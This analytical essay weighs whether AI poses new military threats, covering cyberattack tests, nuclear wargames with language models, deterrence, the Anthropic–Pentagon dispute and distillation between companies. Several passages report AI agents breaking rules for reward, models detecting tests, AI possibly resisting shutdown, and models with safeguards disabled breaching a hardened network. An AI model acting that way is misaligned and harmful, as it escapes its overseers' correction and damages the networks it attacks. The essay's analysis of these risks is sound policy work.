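AI also makes expertise easier to copy, because an army has to train each skilled person separately but can copy a trained network in minutes. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist, told ChinaTalk podcast host Schneider that a Ukrainian drone pilot with AI guidance and about half an hour of training can hit targets more often than elite pilots without that guidance.

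The same copying could help people whom no government controls. This is the main worry of the political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Fearon otherwise doubts that AI will transform relations between great powers, but he writes that if AI let anyone design and release a deadly, infectious germ, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try.

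An attacker may need only one forgotten password or programming error to get into a network, but finding it can take skilled people weeks. Software can search thousands of networks at once and can be copied without a factory. If cyberattacks using such software became cheap and reliable, a country could shut down an enemy's radar or power stations without first building a larger army.

Nuclear deterrence depends on keeping some missiles hidden. A country that expects some of its missiles to survive a surprise attack can threaten to destroy the attacker's cities, so other countries have little reason to attack it. The missiles most likely to survive are on submarines at sea and on mobile land launchers. AI might find them by combining faint signals from sonar, satellites and radio intercepts, which analysts could never compare by hand.

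A missile doesn't try to stop its crew from switching it off, but Rendall and colleagues argue that a very capable AI might, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being shut down. Frontier models can also often detect when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of a 2026 hacking incident involving AI agents from OpenAI and the company Hugging Face as evidence that existing systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward.

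Finally, a lead could compound if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose two countries' AI doubles in capability every six months, and one country is six months behind. The leader's AI is then always twice as capable. Now suppose AI speeds up research so much that capability doubles every month in both countries, while the follower still reaches each level six months after the leader. The leader is now six doublings ahead, which makes its AI 64 times as capable. Nobody can measure capability this neatly, but a lead that meant little at the old pace could matter a great deal at the new one. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half of the AI researchers saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

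### Revolutions in military affairs

The main sceptical framework is older than deep learning. In the 1980s, Soviet theorists feared that American sensors and precise weapons would cancel out their own advantage in troop numbers. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, developed their idea into a general theory of revolutions in military affairs, changes large enough to make older ways of fighting obsolete. *The AI “Revolution in Military Affairs”* (Daniels, 2022) lists four components: new technology, military systems that use it, new ways of operating, and a reorganised force. In 1940 France and its allies had more tanks than Germany, but Germany had put many of its tanks into separate units, which did not have to keep pace with soldiers on foot.

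When Daniels applied this test to AI, he found rapid but uneven technical progress in the United States and China, some new systems, and very little change in operations or organisation. The finding is now partly out of date, because Maven has greatly reduced the number of staff needed for targeting, which is a change in organisation. But Maven has not made any major weapon or branch of the armed forces obsolete.

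Declaring a military revolution too early can also waste years and money. *The Case for Caution* (Plummer, 2025) describes how the US Army reorganised itself in the 1950s to fight with small nuclear weapons, replacing its regiments with "battle groups" that could spread out to survive. The groups proved too small for prolonged combat, the weapons were politically unusable, and the episode lasted nearly a decade. In the early 2000s the Army began redesigning its forces around automated and uncrewed vehicles, then cancelled the programme after spending tens of billions of dollars. Plummer, a former Army officer, thinks AI is still too easy to fool to justify another attempt. In one test, marines hiding in a cardboard box approached an autonomous weapon undetected.

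His nuclear example also shows a weakness in the framework. The Army never found a good way to fight with nuclear weapons on a battlefield, yet by the 1960s either superpower could destroy the other's cities. A technology can therefore be a new kind of threat without changing how armies organise themselves. Marshall's test is a good way to assess the claim that an army without AI will lose its next war, but it is of little use for assessing the threat from engineered germs or an AI that nobody can switch off.

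### Factories, electricity and time

Fearon argues that even a brilliant weapon design has to be manufactured, and that this depends on thousands of small decisions by people who want different things. Suppose a new drone takes a year to design and four years to manufacture in quantity and bring into service. If AI can design it in a week, the total falls from five years to just over four. AI might also shorten the other four years, but only by helping with building, hiring and training, where each step often has to wait for the one before.

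Physical limits also apply to the AI itself. An advanced AI chip and its cooling use well over a kilowatt, so a million chips need more than a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Research also needs experiments, some of which take a fixed time. If a quarter of research time now goes to steps that AI cannot speed up, AI can make research at most four times faster. A lead would then compound much less than the 64-fold example suggests.

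Horowitz, whose theory of adoption capacity concerns such delays, told Schneider that people who expect AGI to transform war often equate a technical breakthrough with adoption by a government. He worries that China might make the breakthroughs later than American companies but put them to use sooner. But he accepts that an AI equal to 10,000 tireless Einsteins would produce many breakthroughs, perhaps including new ways to find submarines.

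These limits are strongest for weapons that must be manufactured. In Iran, for example, American forces struck targets much more slowly than Maven's users could process them. The limits are weakest for cyberattacks, which need no munitions.

### Cyberattacks in 2026

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers run programs that guide an AI model through the steps of an attack. Security testers wrote many of these programs for their own work. One of them, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October. The programs work quickly, search exhaustively and cost little to run.

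The NCSC's findings about the attacks nevertheless support the sceptics. It found that the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness, and that their tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The attacks were also "noisy", which made them easy to detect, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

AI has also sharply increased the number of software flaws being found. The makers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in October alone, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Officials had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks using such flaws. This makes sense, because attackers can't use a fixed flaw against anyone who has installed the fix. But a published fix also shows attackers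 where to look, so they can still break into systems whose owners are slow to install it. David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders at first, because automatic defences are not yet reliable enough.

Better evidence that the threat is new came a week after the NCSC's finding. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, published results from a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network had several modern defences and, unlike AISI's earlier simulations, no deliberately planted way in. Each model started without a password for the company's systems and had to obtain the stored form of the password that controls the research department's computers.

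OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would have only about a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, so the true rate on this network is probably higher. The median run took 15.4 hours, much longer than the headline's five, and cost $168, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every completed run, at a median cost of $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The successful models worked out how the hardened services behaved, tested their guesses and wrote their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

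Progress has also been fast. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that in April, for the first time, a model completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

AISI listed several reasons for caution. It had disabled the models' safeguards and turned off one of Windows's protections. An error in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Most importantly, the network had automatic protection but nobody on duty to notice and respond to an intruder. The NCSC describes current AI attacks as easy to detect, so human defenders are the defence most likely to have stopped the models.

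The NCSC was still impressed by the Zero Energy result, and titled its response *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). This is consistent with its finding a week earlier, which was about real-world attacks, many of them using cheap open models. The Zero Energy result is about what the best models can do without their safeguards, and attackers may have similar models before long. In the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), the head of the agency predicts AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years.

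The newest thing about these results is the price, $168 per run. A Tomahawk cruise missile costs roughly $2 million, enough for almost 12,000 runs. Most runs against real, closely watched military networks might fail, but an attacker could afford many failures. If a poor country or a criminal gang can do what once took a large intelligence agency, that is a new threat even if they use only known techniques.

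### Language models in simulated crises

To test whether AI would make crises more dangerous, researchers have had language models play national leaders or advisers. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues put models in charge of fictional nations. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are long obsolete, but researchers have since run larger studies with newer ones.

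In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair played six games and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action, and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear attack. Occasionally an accident replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told it was an accident.

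No model chose to make a concession or withdraw. Under pressure they sometimes reduced violence, but threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. Large-scale nuclear attacks were rare but did happen. Deadlines made a big difference. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75 per cent of those with a time limit.

Real leaders have behaved differently. In 1962 Nikita Khrushchev withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba, and Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American ones from Turkey. But a leader who expects to die in a nuclear war has a reason to compromise that a language model in a game lacks. Each of Payne's games produced a winner, and the models may have been playing to win.

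*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, tests models on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, with no opponent and no score to win. The researchers varied the country and the wording to make 9,514 prompts and put each one to eight models five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers were threats. Gemini recommended actual nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers, although it was also the model most likely to recommend no escalation at all.

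All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. Random choice among the five options would produce full agreement on about one prompt in 625, so the models do have tendencies. Still, an official who asked one of them the same question twice could easily get different advice. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. This might reflect a stereotype or a reasonable view of a country with weak conventional forces, and the benchmark's results cannot distinguish between the two.

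Together, these studies are good evidence that the tested models were unreliable advisers in a nuclear crisis, but much weaker evidence that AI will cause one. Researchers would need to put experienced people through the same scenarios to find out whether the models are more dangerous than the leaders they would advise. Researchers made this comparison in one earlier wargame between the United States and China, and Jensen and colleagues report that the models could be more aggressive than the experts.

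Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have also said that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Even with such a promise, a tired president could still follow a recommendation from software.

### Submarines, mobile missiles and air gaps

To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy almost all of its nuclear weapons. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea, and AI gives its enemy a 95 per cent chance of finding and sinking each one, independently of the others. The chance of sinking all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, which leaves about a 40 per cent chance that at least one survives. A single American missile submarine can carry about 90 nuclear warheads. To have a 99 per cent chance of sinking all ten, the enemy would need a 99.9 per cent chance against each.

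The chances of destroying each submarine may not be independent, however. A new sensor that revealed one submarine might reveal them all, while the whole fleet might survive because of a hidden fault in the attacker's software. Fearon stresses that no state could rehearse such an attack under realistic conditions, so even a very intelligent AI could not give its leader a reliable estimate of success. This seems right for the large arsenals, but Britain and France are more exposed because each usually has only one missile submarine at sea.

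Mobile launchers on land look more vulnerable than submarines. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, and in that time a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could move up to 20 kilometres in any direction. On open ground, the attacker would have to cover an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If satellites and AI could follow the launcher and redirect the missile until three minutes before impact, the area would shrink to about 13 square kilometres, and one warhead might be enough. The area is proportional to the square of the delay, so faster image analysis could help an attacker a great deal. The defender can respond with tunnels and decoys, and five convincing decoys for each launcher would multiply the number of targets by six.

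Another reply is that nuclear forces are largely air-gapped, meaning their computers have no connection to outside networks. Fearon would separate them further. An air gap helps against hacking but not detection, since sonar can pick up a noisy submarine whether or not it is online. Air gaps can also fail. The Stuxnet program damaged Iranian centrifuges that had no internet connection, probably after somebody carried it in on a memory stick. But Stuxnet took an enormous effort, and disabling a country's communications would delay its missiles without destroying them. The attacker would still have to find the launchers and submarines before the other side restored contact.

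If enough of a country's nuclear weapons would survive an attack, a rival's AI is less threatening than it looks. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half the population of South Korea, yet its nuclear weapons make invading it very dangerous. Fearon concludes that even huge economic growth from AI would not allow one nuclear power to conquer another. That conclusion weakens the premise that falling behind would be a catastrophe for the United States or China. It is much less reassuring for countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally.

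Rendall and colleagues answer that fear could be dangerous even if Fearon is right, because a government that thinks it may lose its missiles will be quicker to fire them in a crisis. Fearon concedes part of this. He expects threatened states to look for other ways to deliver their weapons, such as smuggling them into the enemy's country in advance, and he admits that these measures are also dangerous.

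An unprovoked attack to stop a rival's AI programme is less likely. Horowitz told Schneider that the attacker would have to believe that AGI is a finish line, that coming second is worthless, and that it knew exactly what to hit and when. A government that doubted any of these would probably try to catch up instead of starting a nuclear war.

### Would a faster race be safer?

In her chapter of the RAND collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues, unusually, for reaching AGI quickly. She thinks the period before AGI is the most dangerous, because governments know it is coming but can't tell how close a rival is. The United States and the Soviet Union were similarly unsure of each other from 1945 to 1962, and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A shorter period of uncertainty would leave less time for mistakes. Once AGI exists, governments could use it to simulate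 how a rival would see a blockade or sanctions. Rivals might then begin to share expectations about which moves would lead to war.

Shortening the uncertain period reduces the total risk of war only if it doesn't raise the annual risk too much. With a 1 per cent chance of war each year, ten uncertain years carry a total risk of about 10 per cent. If a race cuts the period to five years but raises the annual risk to 3 per cent, the total is about 14 per cent. Kreps assumes that governments can see roughly how far their rivals have got, and she admits that a state that opens up alone may lose by it. But states in a race have reasons to hide their progress. The nuclear benchmark also casts doubt on her hope for shared forecasts, because 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly in their answers on escalation. Better models might agree more, though nobody has shown that they will.

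In the same collection, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that the speed itself is the danger. He reports that companies that once held back new models for many months now give outside testers a few days or weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have policies that let them relax their safeguards if a competitor does. Brundage expected AI to do nearly every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, while Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. They therefore disagree partly about how long the uncertain period will last if nobody hurries.

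Rendall and colleagues side with Brundage. They want the United States to put safety first and avoid provoking China, which in their view does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence. They infer this mainly from China's public statements and actions, so a secret programme could prove them wrong. But American governments have not consistently acted as if they were in a race either. For example, they have allowed Nvidia to sell advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

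A government's case for racing assumes that AI will be powerful enough to let the winner dominate everyone else, which would be new, but will remain under the winner's control like an ordinary weapon. A nuclear-armed state can survive losing the race if Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, and winning it could be disastrous if Rendall and colleagues are right about control. Fearon also argues that nobody should want to race for godlike powers, because no safeguard could make even their own government trustworthy with them.

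### What would change each side's mind

Daniels suggested some signs of an approaching revolution, including AI that can explain its outputs, reliable ways to test it at scale, and new Chinese or American doctrine built around it. Plummer would want to see AI work reliably while an enemy jams and deceives it. Both are looking for changes in how armies fight, but settling the wider dispute would require evidence on each mechanism.

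| | Would support a new kind of threat | Would support the sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Two sides' automated systems escalate before commanders can step in | Forces that keep people in each decision do just as well |
| **Copied expertise** | Untrained groups make dangerous germs with AI's help | Such groups still fail at production and delivery |
| **Cyberattack** | Cheap AI agents quietly take over networks that skilled people are watching | Ordinary security practice keeps stopping nearly all attacks |
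| **Nuclear forces** | A navy can follow a rival's missile submarines for months | Decoys and quieter submarines keep defeating better sensors |
| **Obedience** | Models that passed their safety tests later resist correction | Tests keep predicting how models behave in use |
| **Compounding lead** | The leader pulls further ahead as AI takes over research | Rivals still catch up within months |

The question about cyberattack is the easiest of these to settle soon, because AISI could repeat the Zero Energy test with skilled defenders on duty. Evidence about nuclear forces will be harder to get. A navy can test new sensors on its own submarines, but if the submarines were easy to find, the navy would have good reason to keep the result secret.

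## 2024 to 2026: what happens when one firm refuses or one country leads

When Google left Project Maven in 2018, many other companies could build an object detector. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 was a harder test of the claim that if one firm refuses, another will do the work. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, later said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, Anthropic's Claude.

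### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract records that a news site obtained by suing the government. All four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". They also agreed to brief officials on their models and forecast the risks of the next ones, and in return they could receive briefings on military missions and plans. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products.

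Anthropic did accept military work. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company's terms for them allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these limits itself, because it could not see what military users typed and could not alter a model or switch it off once the Pentagon had installed it. When Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei whether Claude had played a part in the strike on the Iranian school, he said he did not know.

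In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a new portal for the whole department. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on weapons and surveillance, for different reasons. On weapons, Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, an objection that a better model could remove. His objection to surveillance was that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency may be able to buy location records from a data broker legally. No staff could read millions of them, but a language model could turn them into a file on every person, and a promise to obey the law would not prevent this if the law doesn't cover it.

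The Pentagon held that the government, not a supplier, decides how American forces fight. Michael also said that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions if officials called when they needed one, which he took as a demand for a role in approving operations. This was a fair complaint about the offer, since nobody would want to call a company during a battle. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions.

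### The ultimatum and the two lawsuits

Secretary Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised these concerns. He gave Anthropic until five o'clock on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier whose products might endanger its systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

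Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving departments that depended on them six months to do so, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, the day the notice reached Anthropic, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

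Hegseth had used two laws, which send challenges to different courts, so Anthropic sued in both.

| | Section 3252, from a 2010 law | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| **Court** | Federal district court in northern California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| **Risk the law covers** | An adversary may sabotage or maliciously subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
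| **Ruling** | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that nothing in the record suggested the company would sabotage its own model. The D.C. Circuit disagreed about motive in a two-to-one decision, holding that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Anthropic had said it had no remote switch, but the majority answered that the Pentagon must keep installing new versions and that Anthropic shapes the behaviour of each one in training. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson wrote that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds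 Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argues that the full court will probably agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

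Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The dispute in court was about the penalties. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. If she is right, the next company may agree more from fear of the government than from fear of losing business to a rival. The inevitability claim is that competition drives such decisions, but here the customer also applied pressure, and the government later used export controls against Anthropic too.

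### How quickly others replaced Claude

OpenAI signed an agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. Google and xAI soon made agreements too. On 1 May the Pentagon announced classified-network deals with seven companies, according to Martin's *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026) lists them as Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection AI.

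The Pentagon took longer to install the new models than to sign for them. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved, that Maven had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The move was slightly late, because the 180 days allowed by the Pentagon's order of early March had run out at the beginning of September. Michael also said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. He had led the negotiations and had good reason to describe the change as painless.

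American forces had Claude throughout the transition despite the firm's refusal. The war with Iran began the day after Trump's order, and the Wall Street Journal reported in March that Central Command was using Claude to help identify targets, as The Intercept notes.

Officials also kept working with Anthropic where it had something they wanted, even though the government had just called it a threat. In April the company announced Mythos, a model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity. Amodei discussed it with senior White House officials that month, and news reports in the court record said that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun to deploy it. The Pentagon could find substitutes within months for the work Claude had been doing, but the Mythos case suggests that a company with no close equal would be much harder to replace.

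### What the other companies agreed to

OpenAI says its limits are much like Anthropic's. The first version of its February agreement with the Pentagon drew so much criticism that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Michael to reopen it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) printed the new wording before the two sides had signed it. The new text bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system to spy on Americans in the United States. It also covers data bought from brokers, such as location and browsing records, which the earlier text would have left out because it mentioned only "private information". Altman said the NSA and similar agencies could not use the service without a further change to the contract.

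This partly closes the gap that worried Amodei, but the word "intentionally" leaves room for surveillance that picks up Americans while looking for someone else. OpenAI also says its contract forbids using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) argues that the agreement still allows any use the government considers legal. Outsiders cannot settle this because the government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section before releasing the contract.

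One of the released documents calls for OpenAI to provide models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would rarely decline military requests. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI and the Pentagon say it was a draft and that OpenAI rejected the phrase. Even as a draft, it is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted.

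The government has not yet released Google's and xAI's classified-network contracts, so their limits are harder to compare. Other companies did supply the models, but it is unclear whether any of them agreed to the two uses Anthropic had refused, and OpenAI denies that it did. The inevitability claim needs evidence about those two uses. Replacing Claude for analysis and targeting does not provide it, because Anthropic had been willing to sell Claude for that work.

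Anthropic's refusal probably matters little for autonomous weapons. A drone that picks its own targets needs a small, fast network on board, which many firms can make, more than it needs a large language model in a data centre. The few companies with the best language models have more influence over surveillance than over these weapons, because such models are good at reading and connecting millions of messages and records.

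### Delay, cost and a louder argument

The Pentagon spent about half a year moving to other models and has published no figure for the cost. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its defence-related revenue and reduce its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. More than a hundred corporate customers had asked what the ban meant for them. Lin's preliminary order in March limited the damage, but another company's directors would surely notice the size of the threat.

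The dispute also made the next refusal less effective. Michael now wants several models available at once, partly because the leading company changes so often, and having interchangeable suppliers would make it easier for the department to do without one that refuses.

On the other hand, OpenAI would probably not have improved its surveillance terms if Anthropic had not started the argument. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting their competitor, as did retired senior officers and 149 former judges. Altman urged the Pentagon to offer Anthropic the same terms it had given OpenAI.

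One company's refusal achieves more if it makes other refusals more likely. Suppose four companies each have an 80 per cent chance of refusing a certain use. If they decide independently, the chance that all four refuse is 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent, so the customer will probably find a supplier. If they all follow the first company's decision, the chance rises to 80 per cent. In early 2026 companies faced public criticism and employees' letters, which push them towards refusing together, and a blacklist, which pushes them towards accepting together. OpenAI ended up between refusing and accepting.

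Refusing two uses is also a much narrower step than slowing AI development. Anthropic kept building more capable models throughout the dispute, so the episode does not test Gan's result that one lab's restraint would bring only about a quarter of the benefit of a common rule.

### Twenty minutes at home, four hours at work

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon intended it for more than three million service members, civilian staff and contractors. Officials said Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. The dispute kept Claude out, and the other two did not arrive until 31 August 2026, nearly nine months later (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). ChatGPT first went through months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). The deployment was for unclassified work,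 where the risks are lower than in targeting.

By May more than 1.3 million people in the department had started using the portal, according to a figure that SiliconANGLE repeats. That is very wide use for a tool less than six months old, but it is weak evidence of how much work the tool does. One official told Vincent that staff could not bring work into the office unless they had run it through AI at least once. The rule was partly meant to make them learn, and it would produce many users whether or not their work improved.

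Another official, who pays for Claude at home, said that 20 minutes with it could produce as much work as four hours on government systems. That twelvefold difference is one person's estimate and would vary by job. It arose because the official could not build agents on GenAI.mil, connect it to other software or use it inside an email inbox. The Pentagon had the same models as private customers but had not connected them to the software its staff worked in, much as factory owners once installed electric motors without rearranging the machines.

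### How knowledge leaks between countries

The same claim about competition, applied to countries, is that China will build whatever America declines to build. There is strong evidence that Chinese developers can follow American ones closely, but people disagree about what this implies for a race. In their May 2026 essay, Arbel and Tokson argue that the leader's progress speeds up its rivals, because knowledge about AI leaks in several ways.

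Companies publish some of their AI work. Google researchers described the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Other companies release open weights, so anyone can download the finished network and train it further. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, built some of its models this way from Meta's Llama, and Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had done so well. Armies can download open weights too. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model into a military intelligence tool called ChatBIT, although Meta's licence prohibited military use.

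A company that keeps its weights secret can still lose knowledge through distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. The copier sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce the same answers. This gives it worked examples that would have been slow and expensive to write. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average was roughly 670 exchanges per account, which could pass for a busy customer's normal use.

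Sixteen million exchanges is a lot for distillation. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distill its R1 model into smaller ones. But distillation mostly refines a model already trained on trillions of words, and that first stage still takes a great deal of computing power. The count also comes from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses, and it does not show how much the exchanges improved the copies. Arbel and Tokson mention that DeepSeek's V3 model often identified itself as ChatGPT. This is weaker evidence of copying, because the public web is full of ChatGPT's answers and V3 could have learned to do this from them.

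Theft is the remaining route. AI companies keep their models in networked data centres that are easier to break into than a nuclear laboratory. People can also carry secrets out. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI computers while he was working with firms in China.

### Four months from o1 to R1

Sometimes merely knowing that something works helps a rival. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem in many written steps before it answers. Researchers had long suspected that using more computing power on each answer would help. OpenAI kept its method secret, but the release showed that the approach was worth the money. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way.

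Four months is too short for o1 to be the whole explanation. DeepSeek previewed its reasoning model in November 2024, only about two months after o1, so it had very likely begun the research earlier. If so, DeepSeek might have built the model at nearly the same time anyway, which makes the episode weaker evidence that racing helps rivals. It is better evidence for the inevitability claim, because it suggests that two companies were independently close to the same idea.

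A simple model shows what leaks do to a race. Count progress in steps, and suppose the leader takes 12 a year. The follower would take 6 on its own, but it also copies, and it copies faster when there is more to copy. If it is *G* steps behind, its speed is

6 + *G* steps a year.

The gap stops changing at *G* = 6, when both move at the same speed and the follower is six months behind. If the leader doubles its pace to 24 steps a year, the gap settles at 18 steps, or nine months at the new pace. The leader gains three months, but its rival also ends up moving twice as fast as before. Someone who cares mainly about staying ahead would accept this trade, but someone who fears what either country might build would not.

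If the leader in this model pauses when it is 6 steps ahead, the follower catches up in about eight months. The follower then has nothing left to copy and continues at 6 steps a year, half its previous speed. Trump and Vance are therefore right that a country that pauses alone would lose its lead, and Arbel and Tokson are right that its rival would also slow down. All the numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how fast copying closes a real gap.

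### Is there a finish line?

The White House compares AI to the space race, which clearly ended when astronauts landed on the Moon. Arbel and Tokson reply that military competition in AI has no such end, and that a lead would last only if the winner used it to conquer the other country, wreck its ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation. They think politicians who want any of these should say so openly. They also don't expect a lasting commercial victory, since customers can easily switch models.

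A defender of racing can accept that the race has no finish line. Britain and Germany had none when they competed to build battleships before 1914, and falling behind could still have been disastrous for Britain. But if the race has no finish line, no final sprint would bring safety and let the winner then deal with the risks it had ignored.

The best reply to Arbel and Tokson's argument about leaks comes from their own counterexamples. China's first stealth fighter entered service in 2017, 34 years after an American stealth aircraft did. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Chinese engineers had built a working prototype by early 2025, according to a Reuters investigation, but it had not yet produced usable chips. ASML took nearly two decades to go from a prototype to chips on sale. Arbel and Tokson answer that such leads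 depend on manufacturing, whereas AI spreads through papers, software and people who change jobs.

But AI runs on those chips. A rival can copy the idea behind a model in months and still lack the computing power to train the next one or to run millions of copies. The American lead may therefore last longer in hardware than in ideas. Arbel and Tokson think o1 moved the contest towards ideas, where Chinese laboratories do well. Their argument is only partly convincing, because reasoning models need more computing power each time somebody uses them.

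They also consider whether self-improving AI could give the leader a lasting advantage, but doubt it because returns usually diminish. As a rough rule, a model's performance improves by a similar amount each time its computing power is multiplied by ten, so a country that kept ten times as much computing power as its rival would stay one such step ahead, however fast both grew. They expect the final limits to be electricity and industrial capacity, where China is strong. But they overstate China's strength when they write that it added more generating capacity in 2024 than the whole American grid has. China added about 430 gigawatts, roughly a third of the American total but still several times what the United States built that year.

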